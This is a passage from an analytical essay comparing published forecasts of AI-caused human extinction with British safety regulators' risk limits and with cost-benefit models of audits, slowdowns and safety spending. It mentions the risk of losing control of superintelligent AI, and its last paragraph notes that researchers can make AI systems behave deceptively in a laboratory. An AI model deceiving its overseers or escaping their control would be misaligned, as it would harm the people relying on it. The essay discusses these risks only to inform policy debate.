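| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit: British worker, upper | 100 | 7.5% |
| Estimate: AI experts' median, 2022 | 39 | 3% |
| Limit: member of the British public, upper | 10 | 0.78% |
| Estimate: superforecasters' median, 2022 | 4.9 | 0.38% |
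| Estimate: sceptics' median, 2023 | 1.6 | 0.12% |
| Limit: British nuclear accident killing 100 or more, upper | 1 | 0.078% |
| Limit: US aviation, one aircraft always in the air | 0.88 | 0.068% |
| Limit: member of the British public, lower | 0.1 | 0.0078% |
| Limit: British nuclear accident killing 100 or more, lower | 0.01 | 0.00078% |
| Estimate: least worried sceptic, end of 2023 project | 0.0013 | 0.0001% |
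| Limit: Russell's stricter-than-nuclear proposal, upper end | 0.001 | 0.000078% |

The British limits on risk to a member of the public support three different responses to the published forecasts for 2100. A regulator would ask for the risk to be reduced if a forecast exceeded about 0.008%, and would normally forbid the activity if it exceeded about 0.78%. The superforecasters' and the median sceptic's estimates both fall between these limits. The AI experts' 3% is about four times the upper limit, and the least worried sceptic's estimate is low enough to ignore.

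### What the tolerable region would require

Besides requiring operators to reduce risks in the tolerable region as far as is reasonably practicable, HSE requires a proper assessment of each risk's nature and level, based on the best scientific evidence or, where evidence is lacking, the best scientific advice. It also requires periodic reviews, in case new knowledge or techniques make further reductions possible. A government that treated the superforecasters' estimate this way would have good grounds to require testing, safety research and regular review, but not to halt AI development, because HSE lets operators run tolerable risks for the sake of benefits such as jobs, cheaper production and electricity.

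HSE allows regulators to weight the balance of costs and benefits towards safety, so an operator must adopt a measure unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to its benefit. An advocate can therefore ask for some measures that cost more than their benefits are worth.

People accept comparable risks in some jobs. According to HSE, about one British construction worker in 21,000 died at work in 1999/2000, which is almost exactly the annual risk that the superforecasters' median implies for everyone. In agriculture, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), the rate was about one in 13,000. Those industries continued to operate under safety law. But construction workers are paid for their work and can leave the trade, which is one reason HSE's limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers.

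The superforecasters' figure is more than 70 times the annual risk of death from gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide in Great Britain in the late 1990s, which was about one in 1.5 million averaged over the whole population. The gas risk was already below the level that people often regard as broadly acceptable, yet HSE notes that the deaths still caused public concern, particularly where landlords had avoided the cost of simple safety checks. HSE would not usually demand further action on risks below that level, but would still expect operators to take any reasonably practicable measure.

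The upper limit has exceptions too. HSE rules out a risk above it whatever the benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. ONR may let an ageing nuclear facility exceed an upper limit that is not set in law if no practicable improvement is available in the short term and the operator has a clear plan to reduce the risk soon. It is especially flexible with old waste stores, because shutting them down does not remove the waste and emptying them can temporarily raise the risk. So even the AI experts' 3% would not by itself determine what a government must do, though the developers would need an unusually strong justification for a risk that high.

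The extinction estimates also leave out deaths in catastrophes that humanity survives. ONR's limit for a person living near a nuclear site covers death from any radiation accident there, however many others die. The superforecasters put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and of extinction at 0.38%, which leaves roughly 1.75% for catastrophes that some people survive. If such a catastrophe killed 10% of humanity, about the minimum to count as one, a person's total risk of death by 2100 would be about 0.56%. If it killed 23% on average, the total would reach 0.78% and cross the British upper limit.

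The same correction has an even larger effect on the 2023 sceptics. Their median estimate was 0.12% for existential catastrophe but 1% for AI killing more than 60% of humanity. A 1% chance of that implies an average risk of death of at least 0.6% per person, or about 7.8 in 100,000 a year. By this measure, the sceptics come close to the upper limit and look at least as worried as the superforecasters. A regulator might not count all of these deaths against AI developers, since the question included wars and epidemics in which AI was only one of the causes. Still, an advocate trying to show that sceptics' estimates are high by regulatory standards should probably use their estimates for mass death rather than the better-known ones for extinction.

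### When the risk arrives

The tournament's participants expected the risk to change over time. Their median forecasts, split into three periods, imply these rough annual chances of extinction, again out of 100,000.

| Group | To the end of 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 0.0125 | 1.5 | 7.0 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 54 | 39 |

The superforecasters' rate before 2031 is an eighth of the British lower limit for a member of the public. A regulator who accepted their forecast and looked only at the current year would usually ask for no more than cheap precautions. From 2031 the superforecasters' rate lies in the tolerable region, and after 2050 it rises to about 70% of the upper limit. The experts' rate crosses the upper limit in 2031.

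This result supports acting now less strongly than the average of 4.9 in 100,000 does. But ONR expects nuclear operators to look beyond the current year, with periodic safety reviews that cover at least the next ten years and consider the plant's whole remaining life. These reviews are meant to prompt changes before the risk becomes unacceptable. A review of AI in 2026 would have to consider the years up to 2036, and by then even the superforecasters' rate would have been in the tolerable region for several years.

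Future risk justifies some present measures better than others. A government that expects a tolerable risk in the 2030s has reason to pay for research and train inspectors now, because both take years, but less reason to restrict models already on sale. A government that expects advanced AI sooner than the superforecasters did would also need to assume that the higher rates of risk begin earlier.

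### Limits for accidents that kill many people

Regulators often treat one accident that kills 100 people as worse than 100 accidents that kill one person each. ONR therefore has separate limits for nuclear accidents with 100 or more deaths: an upper limit of one in 100,000 a year and a lower limit of one in ten million. Extinction would meet that threshold, though ONR didn't write the limits with extinction in mind. The superforecasters' estimate is nearly five times the upper limit, and the sceptics' median is about 1.6 times it. Under these limits, unlike those for one person's risk, a regulator would normally forbid the activity at either estimate. The least worried sceptic's figure would still be below the lower limit.

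A limit that stops at "100 or more" deaths is the same for an accident that kills 100 people as for one that kills everyone. One could instead make the limit stricter as the number of deaths rises, so that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times less likely. Starting from one in 100,000 a year for 100 deaths, the limit for the death of 8.3 billion people would be about one in eight trillion a year. The superforecasters' estimate would exceed that limit by a factor of about 400 million, the least worried sceptic's by a factor of 100,000, and even a risk of one in a billion by 2100 by a factor of about 100.

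This extension is the only comparison here that makes the argument work for nearly every forecaster who did not answer zero. It is also the least secure, because it applies a rule for accidents that kill hundreds of people to an accident that would kill tens of millions of times as many. A limit that almost no estimate could meet wouldn't help a regulator tell a dangerous project from a fairly safe one. The regulator would have to forbid each project or find a reason to exempt it.

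British practice is also milder than the limits suggest. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites such as large chemical plants, describes a policy of not enforcing reductions in risks that are "purely societally based", meaning risks that matter only because many people could die at once. In the short term, HSE would like operators to adopt low-cost or reasonably priced measures voluntarily. It expects larger improvements when old plant is due for replacement.

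In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE writes that society rejects some risks because "the consequences are too extreme, however small the likelihood". It adds that uncertainty may sometimes require officials to give more weight to the consequences than to the probability. Human extinction would be an obvious candidate, but the passage names no particular hazard, and a government that applied it literally to extinction would have to forbid any activity with a one in a trillion chance of causing it. Advocates can cite the passage as a reason to take low estimates seriously, but it doesn't give them a number for *t*.

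Regulators can also act when no risk limit has been crossed. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, the British government proposed licensing commercial providers of caving, climbing and similar activities. Officials acknowledged that the historic risk of death was low and that licensing was normally for things like explosives and nuclear installations. The public still wanted it, and the rules came into force in 1996. The case shows that a society may demand strict rules for a small risk if it expects a high standard of care. It is a less helpful precedent for AI extinction because the proposal followed actual deaths.

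### Expected deaths

Advocates can avoid choosing among these limits by multiplying the probability of extinction by the number of people who would die. With a population of about 8.3 billion, the superforecasters' 0.38% gives about 32 million expected deaths by 2100. This is an average over two outcomes, one in which nearly everyone dies from AI extinction and a much more likely one in which no one does.

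The calculation gives about 10 million expected deaths for the sceptics' 0.12% estimate of existential catastrophe, 250 million for the experts' 3%, and 8,300 for an estimate of one in a million. The superforecasters' figure is about 400,000 deaths a year if spread evenly over the century. The sceptics also give a 1% chance that AI will kill more than 60% of humanity, which implies at least 50 million expected deaths, five times as many as their estimate for existential catastrophe.

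These figures are based on a constant population and exclude people who would be born later if humanity survives. Someone who thinks that the loss of future generations matters, or that losing everyone is worse than losing the same number of people in separate accidents, would consider them too low. But the argument does not depend on either belief, because someone who cares only about people living at the time could still think that preventing 32 million expected deaths is worth a great deal of effort.

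However, the size of the risk does not show how much of it anyone can remove, and 32 million expected deaths are a reason to fund a project only if it would prevent some of them. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) starts instead from a reduction in risk. He argues that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the effort is surely worthwhile, because the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

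His arithmetic requires the risk to fall by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.9%. To achieve that, mathematicians would have to remove more than a quarter of the entire risk at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, and about five sixths of it at the sceptics' median. If the risk is one in a million, a fall of that size is impossible. If the same research instead removes a thousandth of whatever risk exists, it saves about 30,000 expected lives at 0.38% and eight at one in a million. Saving 30,000 expected lives might still justify some mathematicians' time, but that is far fewer than eight million.

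### Measures cheap enough for nearly everyone

The argument that low estimates suffice is easiest to defend for cheap measures. If a measure removes a fraction *f* of a risk *P* to a population *N*, it saves *f* × *P* × *N* lives in expectation. A government can multiply that number by the sum it is prepared to spend to prevent one death, then compare the result with the measure's cost.

One fairly cheap measure is LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio launched in 2025 with $30 million to build a "non-agentic" AI, one that does not pursue goals of its own, to help keep other systems safe. If a government would spend up to $10 million to prevent one death, LawZero would need to save three expected lives to justify its initial funding. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, it would have to remove one ten-millionth of the risk. At one in a million, it would have to remove about one part in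 2,800. The requirement would become demanding only at estimates such as one in a billion, where LawZero would have to remove more than a third of the risk. If the risk were zero, it could not justify its funding this way.

So a person could think the superforecasters' estimate is several thousand times too high and still have reason to support some safety research. This argument applies to a much wider range of estimates than the British limits do, and it doesn't depend on whether AI resembles a reactor.

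The test is weak because almost any safety project would pass it if supporters could assume that the project removed a ten-millionth of the risk, and nobody could measure so small an effect. A project might also increase the risk, such as by producing methods that make AI more capable. The case for funding a cheap measure therefore depends less on whether the risk is 0.38% or 0.12% than on whether there is some evidence that the measure helps at all. Research into how models fail, or checks by outsiders, can produce some of that evidence along the way. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Bengio wants independent third parties to look more closely at the companies' safety methods.

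Gowers adds a reason that applies even to people who have no estimate. He had long worried more about climate change than about AI, and he remains undecided about the probability of extinction. But he joined the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which his fellow mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced in September 2026. He didn't know how worried he ought to be, and with such high stakes he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the question. Such research could be worth funding even if it eventually showed that the danger was negligible, since people could then stop worrying and work on other problems.

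Most of the advocates want more than cheap measures. Gowers reports that Tsimerman expects an international treaty slowing AI development would do far more for safety than better mathematics, especially in the short term. According to Whitworth, Russell signed a letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until developers could build it safely. The same arithmetic can support such measures if they work well enough. If the risk is the superforecasters' 0.38%, a treaty that halved it would save about 16 million expected lives, which at $10 million each would justify a cost of about $160 trillion. If the risk is one in a million, the same treaty would be worth at most about $42 billion. A government could easily decide that slowing AI would cost more than $42 billion, and then it would need to know which estimate to believe.

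## The case that the probability decides which actions are justified

A probability of catastrophe that justifies a government in auditing AI developers may be far too low to justify stopping them, so someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% can support audits and oppose a halt. Researchers have calculated how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for the benefits of AI, and most of their answers are about 2% or more. If they are right, the low estimates are a reason to make AI safer but not to give it up.

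### An audit programme and a slowdown

The following example is illustrative, and its costs and effects are invented. Suppose that a worldwide audit programme costs $10 billion and a long slowdown in AI development costs $10 trillion. Each removes 1% of the risk of extinction by 2100, so that a 3% risk would fall to 2.97%. If *P* is the probability of extinction and only the 8.3 billion people now alive count, then

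cost per expected life saved = cost ÷ (0.01 × *P* × 8.3 billion).

| Probability of extinction by 2100 | Expected lives saved | Audit programme, cost per life | Slowdown, cost per life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in a million (least worried sceptic, 2023) | 83 | $120 million | $120 billion |
| 0.38% (superforecasters' median) | 315,000 | $32,000 | $32 million |
| 3% (AI experts' median) | 2.5 million | $4,000 | $4 million |

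Governments compare such costs with the *value of a statistical life*, roughly the most they will spend to prevent one expected death. The Stanford economist Charles Jones writes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that US agencies routinely use $10 million or more. At that value, the audit programme is excellent value for money if the risk is 0.38% or 3%. The slowdown is worth its cost only if the risk is 3%, and neither policy is worth its cost if the risk is one in a million. A superforecaster and an AI expert could therefore agree about the audits and disagree about the slowdown without either making a mistake.

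The audit programme breaks even at a probability of about 0.0012%, or one in 83,000, and the slowdown at about 1.2%. The 2023 sceptics' median of 0.12% is high enough to justify the audits but is only a tenth of the slowdown's threshold. A higher value of life would lower both thresholds, but it would have to reach about $32 million to make the slowdown worthwhile at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%. A government that gave that estimate two-thirds of the weight and the experts' 3% one-third would have a probability just high enough to justify the slowdown.

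Some of the simplifications favour the policies. The example treats everyone alive today as still at risk late in the century, though most of them will have died of other causes by then. It also ignores how far in the future the deaths would occur. If they came 50 years from now and a government discounted them by 3% a year, each cost per life would be about 4.4 times higher, and the slowdown would not be worth its cost even at a 3% probability of catastrophe.

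Whether an action is justified also depends on who pays. If the United States paid the whole bill and counted only its own population of about 340 million, each cost per life would be about 24 times higher. The audits would still be easily justified at 0.38%, at less than $800,000 per American life, but the slowdown would cost about $98 million per American life even at 3%. A country with a high estimate might therefore have good reason to join an international slowdown but not to pay for one alone.

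Counting future generations has the opposite effect. If the probability of catastrophe were one in a million, a government would have to count about 100 trillion lives, instead of 8.3 billion, for the slowdown to be worthwhile. Longtermists, who give great weight to the very distant future, may well accept a number that large, and then almost any estimate above zero would be high enough to justify action. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that this reasoning supports reducing existential risk even if people alive today must make extreme sacrifices, so democratic governments can't base policy on it. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes. Under their approach, the probability still determines how much more.

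### How much of the risk a measure removes

The example assumes that the action removes 1% of the risk. This share matters as much as the probability of catastrophe, because the calculation multiplies the two. The next table shows the slowdown's cost per expected life saved for different shares of the risk removed. The audit programme's costs would be a thousandth of these.

| Share of the risk removed | At one in a million | At 0.38% | At 3% |
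| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | $1.2 trillion | $320 million | $40 million |
| 1% | $120 billion | $32 million | $4 million |
| 10% | $12 billion | $3.2 million | $400,000 |

At a probability of 0.38%, the slowdown becomes worthwhile if it removes 3.2% of the risk instead of 1%. At 3%, it stops being worthwhile if it removes less than 0.4% of the risk. Nobody has measured how much an audit programme or a slowdown would reduce the risk of extinction, and two well-informed people's estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten.

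Such differences can cancel out a disagreement about the probability. Suppose a superforecaster who puts the probability at 0.38% thinks the audits would remove 1% of the risk, while an expert who puts it at 3% thinks they would remove only 0.1%, because inspectors would miss whatever makes a very capable system dangerous. The superforecaster then expects the programme to save about 315,000 lives and the expert about 250,000, so the superforecaster has slightly more reason to support the audits despite being less worried about AI.

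People may also disagree about effectiveness because they fear different things. In the 2023 project, deliberate misuse by people accounted for about half of the extinction risk in the sceptics' estimates, but only about 3% in the concerned participants' estimates. Tighter control of dangerous biological materials, which mainly prevents misuse, would therefore address much more of what the sceptics fear. It would still save more lives under the concerned group's figures than under the sceptics', but the concerned group would have far better uses for the money.

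### How much risk economic growth would justify

The slowdown in the example has a fixed price, but most of what we would lose by stopping AI is the benefits it would have provided. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates how much risk those benefits would justify.

He imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a probability δ of ending humanity in each year of use. Another year of use is worth the risk as long as

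δ × *v* < *g*,

where *g* is the growth rate and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American, Jones takes a year of life to be worth about $250,000 and annual consumption to be about $40,000, which makes *v* about 6. With growth of 10%, the highest acceptable risk is therefore about 1.7% a year. If the risk is lower, people should use the AI until they are so rich, and value their lives so highly, that *v* reaches *g*/δ.

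Jones works this out for two extinction rates that he describes as made up. At 2% a year, people should shut the AI down immediately. At 1% a year, they should keep it running until *v* has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, consumption has to grow by only 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% chance of extinction.

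So at γ = 1, doubling the risk changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none. But this switch happens at an annual risk far above any low estimate. At the superforecasters' average of 4.9 in 100,000 a year, and with γ = 2, the same formula implies that people should run the AI for about 57 years. By then they would be nearly 300 times richer and would have taken a 0.3% risk of extinction.

The acceptable risk also depends on income. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept an annual extinction risk of up to 4% for the same growth, while someone who consumes twice as much should accept only about 0.8%. People in rich and poor countries could therefore agree on the probability of extinction and still disagree about a halt.

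Jones also considers a risk that people take only once, when they adopt the technology. They should adopt it if δ is below a cutoff,

δ* = 1 − *U*₀/*U*₁,

where *U*₀ is total welfare without AI and *U*₁ is total welfare if they adopt AI and survive. He assumes that the economy would otherwise grow at 2% a year and that 1% of people die each year. If AI raises growth to 10%, the cutoff is 4.9% for γ = 2 and 1.9% for γ = 3. Even infinite consumption raises these cutoffs only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because when γ is above 1, there is a limit to how much good any amount of consumption can do a person.

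Longer lives make a much bigger difference. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoffs for 10% growth rise to 29.0% and 26.5%. Preventing deaths from disease directly offsets deaths from extinction, and its value doesn't shrink as people get richer.

Jones finds that giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the cutoff. In his example of infinite consumption with no change in death rates, a lower discount rate reduces the cutoffs to 3.1% and 0.9%, and they approach zero as the discount rate falls to zero. If AI halves the death rate, the same lower discount rate raises the cutoffs above 90%, because all future generations would live longer too.

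The superforecasters' 0.38% is below all these cutoffs. Adopting the AI would therefore be better than giving it up forever, but doing a few years of safety work first might be better still. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out this option. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, adds it to the model, along with growth from sources other than AI. Houlden reported in August 2025 that an error had affected the table of best pauses, and that the corrected code does favour pausing in some cases.

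Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. He notes that many people would consider the first worse, and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs.

### How much to spend on safety

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that people will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the average American produces in a year. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, although he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

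In his main case, a 1% risk of extinction arrives once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. People should then spend 15.8% of GDP each year for the ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. They should spend 8.3% a year if the initial risk is 0.5%, and nothing if it is 0.1%.

The best amount drops to zero because even the first dollar buys too little safety. According to Jones, spending is worthwhile only if, approximately,

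ξ × *T* × *W* > 1,

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years available, and *W* is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, as a fraction of annual GDP. In the main case this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. A risk of 0.1% makes *W* ten times smaller, so the product falls to 0.3. Solving Jones's full equation, which is more exact, puts the cutoff at a risk of about 0.24%.

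That is between the sceptics' 0.12% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. Taken at face value, the sceptics' estimate justifies no spending, and the superforecasters' justifies spending about 5% of GDP. But those estimates cover the whole century, while Jones's model covers ten years. The superforecasters put the risk by 2050 at 0.03%, so their implied risk for the next decade is far too low to justify this kind of spending now.

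The audit programme passed at much lower probabilities because its assumed effectiveness was much higher. If the US economy produces about $29 trillion a year, Jones's main case implies that the first $10 billion removes about 0.012% of the risk, compared with 1% for the audits. A low estimate is therefore a good reason to reject broad, expensive safety spending, but not a cheap project that works unusually well.

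Jones reports that the best share of GDP to spend averages 8.1% across 10 million simulations in which he varied most of the assumptions. A sceptic has little reason to adopt that figure, because Jones gave every risk between 0 and 2% the same weight, so fewer than a fifth of the simulations used a risk of 0.38% or less. In about a third of all the simulations, the best choice was to spend nothing. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

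### When delay also costs lives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths. He assumes that if it goes well, everyone's risk of dying will stay at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a remaining life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Without it, the average is about 40 years. Counting only people alive today, and treating every year of life as equally valuable, launching immediately is better than never launching if

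(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the probability that everyone dies at once. The cutoff is 97.1%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff is still 33.3%.

These cutoffs depend on the assumption that superintelligence is certain to extend people's lives if it doesn't kill them, which many sceptics would dispute. If it had only a 0.1% chance of providing the 1,400 years and otherwise changed nothing, the cutoff would fall to about 3.3%. But even a chance of about one in 9,000 would be enough to outweigh a 0.38% risk of extinction. This is awkward for anyone who argues that a small probability is enough to justify action when the stakes are enormous, because the same reasoning can support going ahead with superintelligence.

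One answer is that a person's thousandth extra year is worth less than their tenth. Bostrom accepts that people may feel this way and observes that few would flip a coin that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. Allowing for such preferences makes waiting more attractive in his models, but doesn't change the best choice when the risk is 1%.

Bostrom also considers waiting until AI is safer, besides launching now or never. He assumes that safety work reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. With a 10% annual reduction, people should launch immediately if the risk is 1% or 5%, wait about eight months if it is 20%, and wait more than nine years if it is 50%. If the risk is 0.38%, no amount of safety progress could justify waiting a year, because the wait would remove at most 0.38 percentage points of risk while about 2.5% of people would die of other causes.

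The 2.5% figure assumes that deaths are spread evenly over a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, which overstates how many people would die during a short delay. At the current rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Using that figure, waiting a year would be worthwhile under the AI experts' 3% estimate if safety work cut the risk by roughly a quarter in that time. Under the 0.38% estimate, waiting would still not be worthwhile, even if the work eliminated the risk.

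Later models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assume that safety work speeds up once developers have a system capable of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to study. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause before releasing the system widely. How long to pause depends on the probability of catastrophe. If the initial risk is 1%, launching without a pause is best in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios. If it is 20%, a pause of 3.6 months to 1.3 years is best in seven of the eight.

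Bostrom also models people who don't know the risk and learn about it by testing the system. He finds that they should usually pause even if the true risk is 1%. But they start by treating seven values from 1% to 99% as equally likely, an average of 50%, so the result doesn't apply to someone who starts with a low estimate.

Bostrom leaves future generations out of this analysis and says that other considerations would matter to an overall judgement. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads Bostrom's paper as a defence of speeding up AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, might benefit from the longer lives, but he worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

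### The risk a person would accept

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines his "Faust parameter" as the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He says it might be as high as 2%. Some readers mistook this for his estimate of the danger. He replied with a separate estimate, also about 2%, of the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction.

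The two numbers are about equal, so they don't determine what Aaronson should want. He also thinks AI is at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he concludes that research should proceed "with extreme caution". He states his tolerance on the assumption that the answers are guaranteed. Someone with the same tolerance who thought AI had only an even chance of providing the answers should presumably accept a smaller risk.

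The table lists the highest one-time risk of extinction that each calculation would allow. Aaronson's figure covers existential catastrophe, which is slightly wider.

| Expected benefit | Highest acceptable risk |
| --- | --- |
| Growth of 10% a year, γ = 3 (Jones) | 1.9% |
| Answers to humanity's greatest questions (Aaronson) | about 2% |
| Growth of 10% a year, γ = 2 (Jones) | 4.9% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate, γ = 3 (Jones) | 26.5% |
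| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate, γ = 2 (Jones) | 29.0% |
| 20 more years of life (Bostrom) | 33.3% |
| 1,360 more years of life (Bostrom) | 97.1% |

Anyone who accepts an estimate of 0.38% should go ahead in every case. At 3%, people should stop if they share Aaronson's tolerance, or if growth is the only benefit and γ is 3. At 10%, they should also stop if growth is the only benefit and γ is 2. Under the British limits, too, 0.38% and 3% justify different responses. But the acceptable risk varies about fiftyfold across the table, so the expected benefits can matter as much as the probability.

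Russell would accept far less risk than any of these figures. His limit for the years to 2100 is roughly 26,000 times lower than Aaronson's 2%. Better forecasts of the risk would not resolve that difference, because it is about how much risk people should accept.

### Measures that might increase the risk

An audit programme might achieve nothing, but some measures could make extinction more likely. People disagree, for example, about whether restricting the open release of AI models would make the world safer. Restrictions might keep powerful models from people who would misuse them, but they might also concentrate power in a few companies and deny outside researchers the models they need to find faults and build defences.

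Suppose someone thinks a restriction has a 60% chance of removing 2% of the risk and a 40% chance of adding the same amount. On average, they would expect it to remove 0.4% of the risk. That would save about 126,000 lives in expectation if the probability of extinction is 0.38%, and about a million if it is 3%. Someone who thought the restriction had a 40% chance of helping and a 60% chance of harming would expect the same number of additional deaths.

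Raising the probability from 0.38% to 3% therefore makes the case for each side, supporters and opponents of the restriction alike, about eight times stronger in its own view. A higher p(doom) gives neither side a reason to change its mind, but it makes finding out which side is right more valuable, for example by studying how people have misused models that are already openly available.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Under that principle, a disputed restriction on open models would be hard to defend, no matter how high its supporters estimate the risk to be. An advocate of the restriction could reply that it is also controversial to believe AI is safe enough to build, and that developers who act on that belief expose everyone else to the risk.

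Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, and in some of his models it is best to speed up first. In one scenario, developers would normally reach AGI in five years. If the initial risk is 50%, they should reach it as soon as possible and then pause for 1.3 years. If the risk is 80%, they should wait until about two years after the normal date before launching. The probability changes whether they should speed up or delay in this scenario because reaching superintelligence sooner also prevents ordinary deaths, and that benefit doesn't grow with the risk of extinction.

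Aschenbrenner and Trammell, whose work Jones summarises, make a different argument for speed. They suggest that humanity may be in a dangerous period, advanced enough to face serious risks but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on protection. Faster growth could shorten that period. Someone who accepts this argument could oppose a slowdown precisely because they think existential risk is high.

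### Whether the recommendations stop changing

Some people reply that above a certain probability, perhaps 1% or 10%, a higher estimate no longer changes what society should do. The reader who said that policy should be very similar at 2% and 17% was making this point, as was the sceptic from the 2023 project who thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same response as a 25% chance.

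In the example, they are correct if the probability is above 1.2%, because both the audits and the slowdown are then worthwhile, so 2% and 17% lead to the same choice. The sceptic's 1% estimate for extinction is just below that threshold. At 1%, the slowdown would cost about $12 million per expected life saved, slightly more than the $10 million at which a life is valued, though a somewhat higher value would justify it.

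The recommendations stop changing at 1.2% only because the example contains two policies. Suppose a government could also halt AI development at a cost of $100 trillion, again removing 1% of the risk. The halt would break even at about 12%, so people at 2% and 17% would disagree about it. Every measure has its own break-even probability:

cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × number of people × value of a life).

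People with different estimates get the same recommendations only if all their estimates exceed the highest break-even probability among the measures a government is considering. Some measures aren't worthwhile at any probability. If the $10 trillion slowdown removed only 0.01% of the risk, its cost would exceed its expected benefit even if extinction were otherwise certain.

In Jones's spending model, the best amount to spend on safety rises with the risk, but more and more slowly. It is 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 0.5%, 15.8% at 1% and 23.2% at 2%. Solving his equation for higher risks gives about 40% at 10% and 46% at 20%. Doubling the risk from 0.5% to 1% nearly doubles the best amount, while doubling it from 10% to 20% raises it by only about a sixth. At the higher risks, people are already spending so much that further safety is very expensive.

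The reply is stronger if society wants the risk below a fixed limit, no matter what that takes. Under Russell's limit, risks of 0.38%, 2% and 17% by 2100 are all at least thousands of times too high, so all three would require the same response. But someone who rejects such a strict limit would have no reason to treat the three estimates alike.

The superforecasters' estimate is too low to justify action in a cost-benefit calculation with a threshold of 1% or 10%. They can still agree with the AI experts and the median sceptic that the audit programme is justified, because it breaks even at one in 83,000. To support the slowdown as well, the experts would have to believe that it removed at least 0.4% of the risk, the superforecasters at least 3.2%, and the median sceptic at least 10%.

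## The case that the estimates are too unreliable to use

All of these calculations start from a probability of catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has one that a government should use. If they are right, advocates of action can't compare the 0.38% figure with regulatory limits, and opponents of a slowdown can't use it to argue that a slowdown would cost too much.

Their new introduction to the 2026 reissue of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* narrows the claim. They object only to using estimates of existential risk from AI in public policy, because they think these estimates make vague fears look more rigorous than they are. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and they generally approve of putting numbers on predictions. Narayanan even advises a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute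 questions regularly about AI.

### Three ways to justify a probability

If someone said there was an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, most people would ask for the evidence before acting. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can respond by pointing to similar past events, deducing the probability from a theory, or asking people to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Past events help when there is a suitable *reference class*, a set of sufficiently similar earlier cases. A car insurer can use the accident records of drivers in the same city, and can tolerate it if a different set of drivers would have changed the estimate by 20%. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, whose research produced the term "superforecaster", points out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but could also count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal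 from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI extinction, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Other extinction risks raise the same difficulty, since any cause of human extinction would have to be very rare or unprecedented, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh in *Extinction of the human species*.

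Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. Scientists can then use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics to estimate how big an impact would darken the skies long enough to destroy agriculture. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the brain, but even a correct answer wouldn't show whether people could control the result. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a similar comparison with Covid, where epidemiologists put hospital data into models and could test the models against actual deaths. Researchers can make current AI systems behave deceptively in a laboratory, but they have no model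 for converting that finding into a probability of extinction.

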